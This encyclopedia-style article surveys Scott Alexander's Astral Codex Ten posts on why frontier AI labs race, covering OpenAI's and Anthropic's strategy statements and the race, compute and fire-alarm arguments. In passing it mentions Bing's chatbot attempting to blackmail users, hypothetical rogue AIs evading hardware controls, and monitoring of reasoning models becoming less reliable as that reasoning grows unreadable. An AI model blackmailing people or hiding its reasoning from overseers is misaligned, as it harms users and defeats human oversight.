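# Astral Codex Ten on frontier AI labs and their reasons for racing

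## The blog, its author and the companies he writes about

Astral Codex Ten is a blog by the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander. It covers medicine, science, economics and politics, and since 2022 Alexander has repeatedly asked why companies that call artificial intelligence (AI) dangerous keep building it so quickly. On this question he writes mostly about frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The most relevant here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three now compete to build AI, although each had founders who worried that it could go catastrophically wrong.

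Alexander shares friends and a subculture with the people he criticises, which helps him understand how they reason but also gives him some motive to go easy on them.

### From Slate Star Codex to Astral Codex Ten

Alexander was born in 1984, studied philosophy, and received his medical degree from University College Cork in Ireland in 2012, according to a biography on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and argument, and that funds and staffs much AI safety work. He first wrote under the name Yvain on LessWrong, a community blog, and started his own site, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013. Slate Star Codex grew out of what Alexander calls "the rationalist community" (*What is Astral Codex Ten?*), a mostly online subculture whose members try to tell truth from falsehood using ideas from probability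 theory, cognitive science and AI. Many rationalists were arguing about the dangers of superhuman machines years before ChatGPT existed.

Alexander changed the blog's name after a dispute with the New York Times. In June 2020 a Times reporter preparing an article on Slate Star Codex told him that it would include his surname, which he had tried to keep private ("Scott Alexander" is his first and middle name). He deleted the whole blog. That day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, an admirer, wrote in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that the article was going to be positive and that the paper regarded including the surname as a matter of policy. On 21 January 2021 Alexander opened Astral Codex Ten on the newsletter platform Substack. In his first post there, *Still Alive*, he recounted that he had quit his job so that his employer would not suffer from the fallout. The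 Times article followed three weeks later under the headline "Silicon Valley's Safe Space" (MetaFilter user "Sokka shot first", *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex*, 2021).

### His ties to the labs, and how he discloses them

Subscriber lists are private, so outsiders cannot count how many lab employees read the blog, but the indirect evidence is fairly good. The encyclopedia article *Slate Star Codex* describes the old blog as a primary venue of the rationalist community, and the labs drew staff and money from that community and from effective altruism. In November 2023 Alexander looked through the author list of one well-known Anthropic paper and recognised at least eight effective altruists, plus four more on the company's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models. The passage appears in *Anthropic*, an entry in a machine-made index of the blog. Aaronson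 later did alignment research at OpenAI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of two people the Times article quoted in Alexander's defence. The other was the journalist Kelsey Piper. Alexander mentioned this in May 2024 in what he labelled a "weird personal note", which the index entry *Altman* reproduces, and added that he remained grateful to both. The note came directly after an item on Piper's reporting that OpenAI had threatened to take back equity from former employees who criticised the company, and that Altman's signature was on the documents.

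Alexander usually discloses a tie in the post itself, next to the judgement it might bias. His page about the blog names the rationalist community but no AI company. His fullest disclosure is in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post from March 2023, where he writes that people at OpenAI have been very nice to him and that he likes them. He takes this as a reason to doubt his own judgement, because people at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in a fraud a few months earlier, had also been likable and very nice to him. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism. Alexander drafts the warning he wishes he had given himself, about a man named Sam who says kind things about your blog, founds a multibillion-dollar company to save the world and seems to cut some ethical corners. The description is meant to fit Sam Altman of OpenAI as well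 as Bankman-Fried.

His ties to Anthropic come more from the effective altruism movement than from any one friendship. In the November 2023 post he listed the company among effective altruists' achievements, because they had helped found it and, he said, still had majority control of it. He named Bankman-Fried, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn among its original investors. A reader who discounts his gentler remarks about Altman therefore has the same reason to discount his gentler remarks about Anthropic. But in August 2022 he wrote that Anthropic would probably end up building the "Torment Nexus", internet slang for an invention that a cautionary novel warned against building, and that it was "only a matter of time".

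Alexander also has his own forecast to defend. In April 2025 he and four co-authors, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass their makers within a few years, while an American lab races a Chinese one. He announced it on the blog and still writes about it in the first person plural, as when he recalls in an autumn 2026 post that critics "accused us of misleading readers". If progress stalls, he will look wrong in public. He therefore comes to his arguments about the labs already committed to the view that time is short, though this doesn't make the arguments any worse.

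### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI about as capable as a human across most tasks. In 2023 Alexander defined it only as human-level AI. By June 2026 he had a more testable definition, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which he gave in a summary of his beliefs on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), the blog's audio edition. The definition matters because a company's promise to change its conduct when AGI is near means very little until someone settles what counts as AGI.

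Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. When Alexander explains the labs' reasoning, he uses made-up IQ scores to illustrate levels of capability, with 200 for an AI that people could probably still deal with and 1,000 for one that they might not be able to. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Some alignment researchers work inside the labs and some outside, and much of the disagreement over how fast to develop AI is about how many years they will have to finish that work.

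Compute, the chips and processing power that companies use to train and run AI, is expensive, and this explains much of what happened to the companies. In Alexander's example, a lab that has just spent $100 million on computers will need a while to gather $1 billion for the next ones.

### Three labs and their founding purposes

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, an early 2025 Astral Codex Ten post that Alexander based on material from an unnamed outside expert, DeepMind began with high ideals of putting safety first and responsibly stewarding the "Singularity", the point at which AI transforms everything. But nobody had yet worked out the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute and data that go into it. The founders underestimated how much money they would need, ran into a financial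 barrier, and sold the company to Google in 2014.

Elon Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with the mission to "build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence for the benefit of humanity". They chose this form to spare OpenAI what had happened to DeepMind. Donations from Musk and other idealists funded it for a while, but it still needed money, and Altman wanted a for-profit arm that could take investment. Musk says he objected to the focus on profit, while Altman says Musk agreed to it but wanted to be in charge. Musk left, and OpenAI created the subsidiary.

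The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. They pitched it, in Alexander's words, as "an even-more-safety-conscious alternative". It raised $580 million in 2022, and he wrote that most of the money came from rationalists and effective altruists whom the safety pitch had convinced. The founders made Anthropic a public benefit company, which is a for-profit company committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders.

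By September 2023 Alexander thought he saw a pattern. A few true believers had started AI companies early, when hardly anyone else was interested, and had hired the talent. The big technology companies struggled to catch up, so they bought or invested in the start-ups. The start-ups agreed because they could no longer grow without outside money. Google had bought DeepMind, and OpenAI had partnered with Microsoft. Anthropic, the last holdout, accepted an investment of between $1.25 billion and $4 billion from Amazon that month.

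### How the race began, on Alexander's account

In the March 2023 post, Alexander writes that in the early 2010s everyone in alignment wanted to avoid an AI race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so the plan was to leave it alone so it could go slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. When OpenAI came along, he writes, Musk "murdered that plan, mutilated the corpse, and danced on its grave", and after Musk left, the remaining team did everything it could to challenge the rest of the industry. Alexander adds that OpenAI has never properly explained why.

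A company with no serious rival can spend an extra year on testing and lose only that year. If it has a rival, the same delay may erase its lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead of its nearest competitor. It would then also lose its say over how carefully anyone proceeds.

The account is weaker as history. Alexander is recalling the mood of a circle he belonged to, and he cites no document for the plan. He also gets a date wrong, describing DeepMind in the same post as "establishing a lead in 2008", two years before it existed. More seriously, he leaves out DeepMind's sale to Google, which came before OpenAI was founded. In the blog's 2025 account, Musk helped start OpenAI because DeepMind had already lost its independence and he did not trust Google, or any corporate owner, with AGI.

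Musk tells it that way too. In his complaint against OpenAI, which the 2025 post quotes, his lawyers wrote that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had won his donations by promising "a counterweight to the other dominant players in the AI space". Musk has a strong motive to say this, since he wants his $44 million gift to look like charity, but the order of events supports his account. By 2015 a careful, independent DeepMind was no longer available as the alternative to a race, and the remaining choice was whether Google would have a competitor.

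That only partly excuses OpenAI's founders. With no close competitor, DeepMind might still have moved slowly inside Google, and that may have been all the safety advocates were hoping for. Alexander complicated this in September 2023, when he remarked in passing that Google had steamrolled DeepMind's safety-conscious culture, without saying when. If it happened before OpenAI appeared, the plan had already failed and he blamed the wrong people in his March story, but the story holds up rather well if Google became impatient only once ChatGPT threatened its business.

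Another objection comes from inside the safety movement. Commenting on an EA Forum link to the March post (*Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*), a former climate activist who had once organised a protest outside Exxon's offices pointed out that the front-runners in the feared race were all AI safety companies, and concluded that the AI safety community had created the race itself. This is harder to answer than Musk's complaint, because people who feared careless AI started both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely.

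### The posts in order

The sequence below includes most of what Alexander has published on the labs. From June 2026 on, the dates are for the podcast, which comes out after the written posts. A reader named Jeremiah records it. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) gives the order of the titles from spring 2026.

- August 2022: *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, on whether people who fear AI should fight the labs or work with them.
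- March 2023: *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on OpenAI's reasons for speed and what is wrong with them.
- April 2023: *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on whether being first with a technology usually matters.
- November 2023: *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, written after OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back.
- Early 2025: *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, on the plan to free the company from its nonprofit, with the unnamed expert's help.
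- April 2025: *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement of the scenario.
- November 2025: *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on what safety rules would cost the United States.
- February 2026: *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, on the company's refusal to drop limits on military use of its models.
- March 2026: *"All Lawful Use": Much More Than You Wanted To Know*, a guest post on the contract language in that dispute.
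- March 2026: *Mantic Monday: Groundhog Day*, on how prediction markets reacted when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".
- Spring 2026: *Every Debate On Pausing AI* and *The PauseAI Protest: A Photo-Essay*, on the campaign to halt development.
- June 2026: a list of his own AI beliefs, which he wrote after a spat with someone who had misread them.
- August 2026: "Plan A", a proposal for America and China to regulate AI jointly by keeping track of the chips, and a reply to objections, both on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast.
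- October 2026: *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, against an economics blogger who expects alignment to happen by default, and *The Specter Of Neuralese*, on AI reasoning that humans cannot read.
- November 2026: *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, a reply to the psychologist's case that AI might not be so dangerous.
- November 2026: *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, against the theory that the labs' warnings are a sales pitch or a bid for friendly regulation, also on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast.

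## Why AI labs say they should keep building fast

Alexander's March 2023 post was a reply to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a short strategy statement by Altman that OpenAI published on 24 February 2023, about three months after releasing ChatGPT. Altman showed drafts to colleagues, rivals and critics. A copy on the Alignment Forum that keeps the footnotes, *Sam Altman: Planning for AGI and beyond*, shows that he thanked people including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is very pessimistic about alignment.

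### OpenAI's statement of February 2023

Altman defines AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", a higher bar than the human-level AI Alexander had in mind. He expects it to bring abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific discoveries. He also expects "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption", and writes that OpenAI will operate as if these risks are existential, meaning they threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. Because the benefits are so large, he doesn't think it is possible or desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever, but he does recommend slowing down at certain points.

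Altman's main proposal is gradual deployment, releasing successive models so that society and researchers can adapt to each. If a company released nothing until it had AGI, nobody outside would have any experience with such systems, and the company would discover its mistakes when they were most dangerous. He calls this a "one shot to get it right" scenario. If weaker models come out first, legislators have time to write rules, the economy can adjust, and people can work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

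He also writes that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, so a company can't plan everything in advance and has to learn from how people use its systems. His footnotes give two examples from OpenAI itself. The founders did not expect larger models to matter as much as they did, and they originally thought OpenAI should release everything it made, which Altman now considers a mistake.

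OpenAI also changed its mind about its 2019 decision to temporarily withhold the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company came to see the decision as "outsized caution" from a time when it pictured AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed because he thought the staged release already followed the philosophy of gradual deployment.

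Altman rejects the idea that safety and capability are separate projects. He writes that OpenAI's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. The company planned to use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models in the short term, and to suggest new alignment techniques in the longer term. Altman adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to rise.

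OpenAI also proposed some checks on development. It said independent audits before the release of new systems were important, and promised more detail later that year. It wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model, and it wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. Altman was more tentative about independent review before training starts and about limiting how fast the most advanced developers increase the compute they use for new models, saying these steps "may be important" at "some point". Developers would agree on the compute limit together, so OpenAI was not offering to slow down alone.

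Altman says OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, for instance because releases were accelerating an unsafe race. He gives no test for deciding when that has happened. His case depends mostly on the premise that people can learn enough from each model before the next one arrives, and that the lessons will still apply to it.

### Alexander's reconstruction

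Gradual deployment is a reason to release models instead of developing them in secret, but it doesn't by itself justify hurrying. Alexander pointed out that a company could release one model, wait until society and researchers had absorbed it, and then release another. He therefore looked for longer arguments that might connect OpenAI's plan with its pace, and came up with the race argument, the compute argument and the fire alarm argument.

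These three arguments are Scott Alexander's guesses at the company's reasoning, based on debates he had heard. "I haven't asked them and I don't know for sure," he wrote in Astral Codex Ten. In each, the company accepts that faster research shortens the time left before dangerous AI arrives, which he calls burning timeline. It hopes that using up a lot of time now will gain a little more later, when researchers can use it better.

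### The race argument

The race argument is that careful labs should stay ahead now so that they can slow down later, when safety work is worth more. It has four premises:

1. Alignment research works better on stronger models. Researchers who studied industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful. In 2023 they could study how to stop language models from saying bad words, but they couldn't study how to stop AGI from inventing superweapons, because no AI could do that.
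2. The careful developers are ahead, by two years in Alexander's example. He notes that the people who make this argument usually mean themselves by "the good people", and that "the bad people" are usually some combination of Mark Zuckerberg and China.
3. The careful developers can spend their lead at any time, but only once. If they slow down for two years, their rivals catch up and they no longer set the pace.
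4. If they spend the lead now, alignment researchers get two extra years with weak models. If they spend it in five to ten years, just before dangerous AI appears, researchers get two extra years with models that are nearly dangerous, and those years are worth more.

It follows that the careful developers should go at full speed now and slow down later.

Suppose that at full speed the careful lab would reach dangerous AI in year 10, and its nearest rival in year 12. If the careful lab pauses immediately for two years, both labs arrive in year 12. If it races until just before year 10 and then pauses, it can also wait until about year 12. The world gets twelve years either way, but with the late pause, researchers spend the last two studying a nearly dangerous model. With the early pause, the careful lab has used up its lead by the time it reaches that stage and has no spare time to check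 its work. This assumes that the rival arrives in year 12 however fast the careful lab goes.

Alexander returned to the idea in October 2023 in *Pause For Thought*, his review of a debate about pausing among people who all thought AI was dangerous. He called it the "Surgical Pause". If the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the right length for a pause seems to be 1.9999 years, which gives researchers as much time as possible while the West still finishes first. In theory, the leading lab could do this without a treaty or even an agreement with other labs. But it might not know when dangerous AI is close or how long its lead is, so supporters suggest being very conservative about both.

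OpenAI's statement contains only traces of this. Altman never claims that OpenAI has a lead or is saving one for later. He expects that AGI developers will need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". He also mentions the assist clause in OpenAI's charter, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and start helping it. Like the race argument, both place caution near the end of AGI development.

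The argument for racing depends most on the lead lasting. A two-year lead in 2023 would not help alignment researchers in 2030 if rivals had caught up by then, or if the lab no longer wanted to give up that lead.

### The compute argument

Alexander's compute argument is about the period when AI is smarter than people but they can still manage it, which he places between IQ 200 and IQ 1,000 on a made-up scale. He thinks a long period would help alignment research. An IQ 200 AI would be dangerous enough to show researchers the behaviour that worries them, such as inventing superweapons, but weak enough for them to correct it. It would also probably be on humanity's side most of the time, so it could do some of the alignment research itself.

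How long the interval lasts depends on what limits progress. AI improves partly through better algorithms, meaning more efficient ways to train and run it, and partly through more compute. A lab can find a better algorithm suddenly, without anyone outside noticing. Adding compute takes money and time, and large chip orders are hard to hide. Alexander writes that if terrorists or a rogue AI tried to buy a billion-dollar computer from Nvidia, someone would probably notice and stop them.

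If researchers do little work on AI in the meantime, many easy improvements to algorithms will remain undiscovered, and an IQ 200 AI could use them to reach IQ 1,000 on the computers it already had. But if people find those improvements first, the AI will have few left to find and will need more hardware to improve much further. Research done now therefore makes later progress slower and easier to see.

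A footnote by Altman gives some evidence of what OpenAI actually thought about this argument. He sorts the possibilities by whether AGI comes soon or late, and by whether the takeoff, the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, is slow or fast. He writes that many people at OpenAI think the safest of the four combinations is "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". They also think an early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is computing power that has built up without AI developers making full use of it. Once they can use it all, AI may improve in one large jump.

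Altman worries about a stock of unused hardware, while Alexander's March version is about undiscovered algorithms. Alexander also describes the hardware problem in *Pause For Thought*, as an objection to a six-month pause. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and companies would rush to use all the improvement at once when it ended. Gradual progress would give them more chance to find and fix faults in relatively simple models.

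In the same footnote, Altman says shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination", but he doesn't explain why. Elsewhere he considers it lucky that AGI seems to need huge amounts of compute, because the world will know who is working on it. That fits Alexander's point about conspicuous hardware. The need for compute also gives some purpose to the compute limit in OpenAI's statement, since such a limit would slow AI most when developers had no way to improve it with less compute.

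The most important premise is that people will find most of the easy discoveries before an AI can find them on its own. If plenty remained, rushing the research would have brought that AI sooner without preventing the jump.

### The fire alarm argument

Alexander's fire alarm argument is that faster progress now may bring a frightening but survivable incident earlier, leaving more time to respond. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, tried to blackmail some of its users in early 2023, nobody was harmed and people laughed about it. Alexander's example of a more serious incident is an AI that murders a few people with a drone. Everyone would then agree that AI is dangerous, more of the world's best scientists might go into alignment, and the labs might find it easier to agree on a truce.

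Alexander would like the scare to come five years before misaligned superintelligences start building superweapons, because five months might be too short for anyone to respond usefully. He suggests that moving faster now might widen this gap, an argument that relies on the other two. Presumably a lab with a lead could slow down after the scare, and a shortage of compute would delay the next big improvement.

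OpenAI's statement contains no argument like this. A company would find it awkward to publish one, since it comes close to welcoming a deadly accident with its own product or a competitor's. The argument depends most on the premise that people would respond to a scare quickly and sensibly.

Alexander thought burning timeline was a good deal only if it produced extra time later, a little of that later time was worth a lot of time now, and everyone involved did their part without a mistake at the last second. He was sceptical of all of this.

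### Anthropic's reason for building frontier models

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023, twelve days after OpenAI's statement. The company thinks rapid progress will probably happen whatever it does. It writes that it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but it has to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". It argues that a safety-minded organisation should be at the frontier while this progress continues.

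Anthropic argues that safety research needs the largest models, for several reasons. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers can't make much progress on them without such systems. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI and debate, also fail on small models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. In debate, AIs argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Researchers also have to see how a method changes as models grow, since a technique that works on today's model may not work on the next.

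Anthropic thinks it has to develop its own systems to do some kinds of safety research. It says in a footnote that ordinary access to other companies' models, such as sending them questions over the internet, is not enough. Interpretability research looks inside a model, and other safety work involves retraining it. Anthropic also thinks research alone isn't enough, and wants to know how to put the latest safety research into real systems quickly.

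Anthropic admits that this creates "a difficult trade-off". Safety research that requires frontier models may speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. But if the most careful researchers hold back too much, they will always be working on systems far behind the ones that matter. Anthropic describes its strategy as balancing these dangers, and it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if they met safety standards.

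Anthropic does not know whether alignment will be easy, hard or impossible. If it is impossible, the company says its role would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. It expects that only large models can provide that evidence, which gives it another reason to build them. This resembles the fire alarm argument, except that the warning would come from an experiment rather than a disaster that kills people.

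OpenAI and Anthropic agree that safety research is best done with the best models. They differ more on the public's role in that research. OpenAI wanted to release models because it expected to learn from how people used them. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable. Many people at OpenAI thought an early AGI might be safer, but Anthropic does not argue in its statement that faster progress is good in itself. Anthropic also doesn't need to be ahead of other labs to do its research, as long as it stays close enough to the front to study the same problems.

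A second reason people often give for having a careful lab at the frontier is that it can influence the others. The 2023 statement has little about this. Anthropic hopes to "find and propagate" safe ways of training powerful systems, and it suggests that other developers will have a reason to invest in alignment research if it makes models more valuable to users. In his notes on the statement, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that it had no discussion of how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, or why those labs would pay attention to its safety work.

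Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made the argument more openly. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that he and his colleagues had left OpenAI because they felt its leaders did not take these concerns seriously. He called the years since then almost "a side-by-side experiment" in doing things two ways. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes the company's purpose as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety.

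The research argument depends on the premise that the important safety problems can't be studied on models somewhat behind the frontier. The influence argument works only if rivals copy Anthropic's caution and don't just speed up in response to its products.

### The labs' case in 2026

By autumn 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic still wanted to build more powerful AI, but no longer as fast as possible. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that around 2017 the company sought far more compute than it had planned, because its researchers saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. This reasoning is closer to Anthropic's than to anything in Altman's 2023 statement.

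Pachocki now sees defence as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he thinks there is only a short time to secure critical systems using the best models available. Later, defenders would need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents and invent new kinds of protection. This works only if defenders gain more from each new model than attackers do. He warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

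He also gives examples of safety work that depended on more capable AI. When OpenAI built models that reason in words before answering, its researchers could monitor them by reading that reasoning. He concedes that this method is becoming less reliable as the models improve. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) goes further and says that the company will need AIs to "iterate alongside us" to make enough progress on alignment. Alexander expressed the same hope in the compute argument, where the IQ 200 AIs do some of the alignment research.

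Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei similarly writes in his September essay that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his reason. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment. This is roughly the late pause in the race argument, and Amodei thinks the time for it has come. He adds that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime. Altman said he agreed that frontier development needed pacing.

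Neither company concluded that it should stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their models, so how to build AI matters as well as whether to build it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), one of Alexander's co-authors on *AI 2027*, quotes him as calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But he objects even to a temporary pause, whereas in 2023 Altman had ruled out only stopping forever. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

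## The case for working with safety-minded labs

Many people who fear AI, including Lifland, would like its builders to slow down. For years, though, most of them did not campaign against the labs, and many took jobs there. Alexander tried to explain why in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published about four months before ChatGPT. The post's first heading, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, is also the title of the audio edition (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), which dates the post to 8 August 2022.

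Alexander asks his readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists all belonged to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would do "fossil fuel safety", and everyone would go to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI already worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest companies making AI more capable. (In 2023 he used ExxonMobil for a much harsher comparison with OpenAI.)

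People at the labs probably saw nothing odd in this, he writes, since building airplanes and keeping them from crashing also go together. But many safety researchers believed that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align it, and that the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody did. Given those beliefs, helping to build superintelligence looks counterproductive.

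AI safety advocates could have opposed the labs without breaking the law. Alexander rules out violence, which he thinks would immediately lose them all their support. But they could have shown mild disapproval when friends took jobs making AI more capable, or campaigned for regulation. Even clumsy rules might have worked, since he thought European restrictions on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. The most common question from readers of his AI safety posts was why the movement wasn't doing more to oppose the labs.

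### Why advocates did not fight the labs

Alexander starts with the safety concerns of the leading labs' founders. Legg, at DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Hassabis had said that as superintelligence came closer, it might be best to pause and analyse the systems in minute detail, with help from mathematicians as good as Terence Tao. Altman had said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

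These remarks show that the founders had thought about the danger. They are weaker evidence of what the founders would do about it, and Altman's could be read as a reason to invest. Alexander couldn't work out why OpenAI's founders had set up a rival to DeepMind. Altman's explanation involved asteroids, and Alexander found it weak. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of extinction from an asteroid at 0.0001% per century and the risk from building AI too fast at 10%, which is 100,000 times higher. The argument is stronger if the asteroid stands for a likelier threat, such as an engineered plague or a nuclear war.

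His second reason is that a shaming campaign would most harm the companies most capable of feeling shame, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders changed their minds or their employees quit, the lead would pass to the companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety.

Advocates also benefited from the labs. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and Alexander insists that these teams did good work and weren't just for show. The movement also had to recruit from students, academics and open-source programmers, most of whom were neutral or mildly positive about safety. If it attacked AI research, they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also agree to stopgaps. One group was trying to get them all to accept a common policy on publishing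 potentially dangerous results, and the companies were at least listening. If Hassabis did slow down near the end, advocates might persuade other labs to join him.

Alexander called the argument for turning against the labs "pretty slim, actually". He doesn't mention that a movement that depends on the labs for salaries and models has more to lose by criticising them, so its members may stay friendly long after a company has stopped deserving it.

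### OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048

Alexander asked whether advocates would rather have OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook reach it in 2044. He expected OpenAI to try whatever half-baked alignment methods researchers had by then, even if they took time and money. But Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible".

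Government could perhaps slow both companies at once. Alexander imagines a coalition of algorithmic fairness campaigners, anti-tech conservatives, trade unions and civil libertarians. He also considers rules on training data, government-backed safety standards, and a cosy arrangement that lets only three big companies research AGI and makes them do it slowly. As a "sort-of-libertarian" he hates this last idea, but he would accept it if nothing else worked. The biggest problem is that American rules don't bind China, so he adds a third possibility, that China gets superintelligence in 2048.

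He says that 2040 and 2044 are made-up numbers. If the real dates were 2030 and 2060, he writes, the extra thirty years might improve alignment so much that even sceptics would pay attention. The choice therefore depends on how much alignment research improves during the delay and how much of it the less careful company would use.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that OpenAI would build AI in 2040, when alignment methods work 30% of the time, and Facebook in 2044, when they work 45% of the time. Suppose also that OpenAI is 90% likely to use the methods and Facebook 50% likely, and that AI built without them goes badly. The chance of a good outcome is then 27% with OpenAI (0.9 × 0.30) and 22.5% with Facebook (0.5 × 0.45), so advocates should prefer OpenAI. But if Facebook were 60% likely to use the methods, the chances would be equal and any further delay would favour Facebook, and nobody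 knows these quantities to within ten percentage points.

The choice has other weaknesses. Alexander keeps Facebook's date at 2044 whatever happens to OpenAI, but AI companies copy each other's methods and hurry when a rival does well. Without OpenAI, Facebook would have less to copy and less reason to hurry, though it might also hire OpenAI's staff. He also assumes that OpenAI in 2040 would still resemble OpenAI in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his post, where he reports that Google was stripping DeepMind of its autonomy and expects Anthropic to go wrong eventually. If companies usually become less cautious as they grow, advocates who protected OpenAI in 2022 might find it no more cautious than Facebook by 2040.

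The China option depends on the two countries having no agreement. Alexander thought a treaty was possible in principle but sounded really hard. When he told people in AI policy this, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment. "Okay, fine, you win this one," he writes, but he doesn't follow this up. It is a big concession, because if a treaty is no harder than alignment, advocates who have spent years on alignment can't dismiss a treaty just because it is hard. In 2022 he could find nobody with a plan for competition with China. The policy people he asked said that somebody else was probably working on one, or that maybe it was a secret. He has since written about the competition at length.

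### How far Alexander endorsed this

Alexander has twice said that readers took his post for a stronger statement than he meant. The index entry *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* includes a note from 18 September 2022 in which he called it "an overview of different opinions rather than a strong defense of one side". Six months later, in *Open Thread 268*, he wrote "I'm not against it" and asked people to stop citing him as an "authority" against slowing AI. He explained that every few weeks someone would write an essay saying that people should try to slow AI, with no specifics, and everyone would agree and nothing would happen. He had wanted to get the discussion past that stage, but people kept writing the same essays and added that he must be the obstacle.

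This is mostly fair. Much of the post reports how people in the movement were thinking, and several of its ideas are ways to slow AI down. But he speaks for himself when he calls the argument for betrayal slim. He seems to have thought attacking the friendliest labs was a bad tactic, and to have been undecided about regulation and treaties.

### Katja Grace's reply

The September note was about an interview in which Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argued with his post. She gave her full reply on 22 December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She tentatively guesses that slowing AI is right, and complains that the safety movement had dismissed the idea almost without thinking about it.

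Grace thinks advocates were applying a double standard. They had spent over a decade trying to design a superhuman machine with acceptable values, and the difficulty had only made them more enthusiastic. But when somebody suggested persuading people not to build a dangerous one, they called it unrealistic. She writes that the field of alignment would not exist if they had treated it that way in 2005. Alexander had conceded much the same about the treaty, but Grace makes it her main point.

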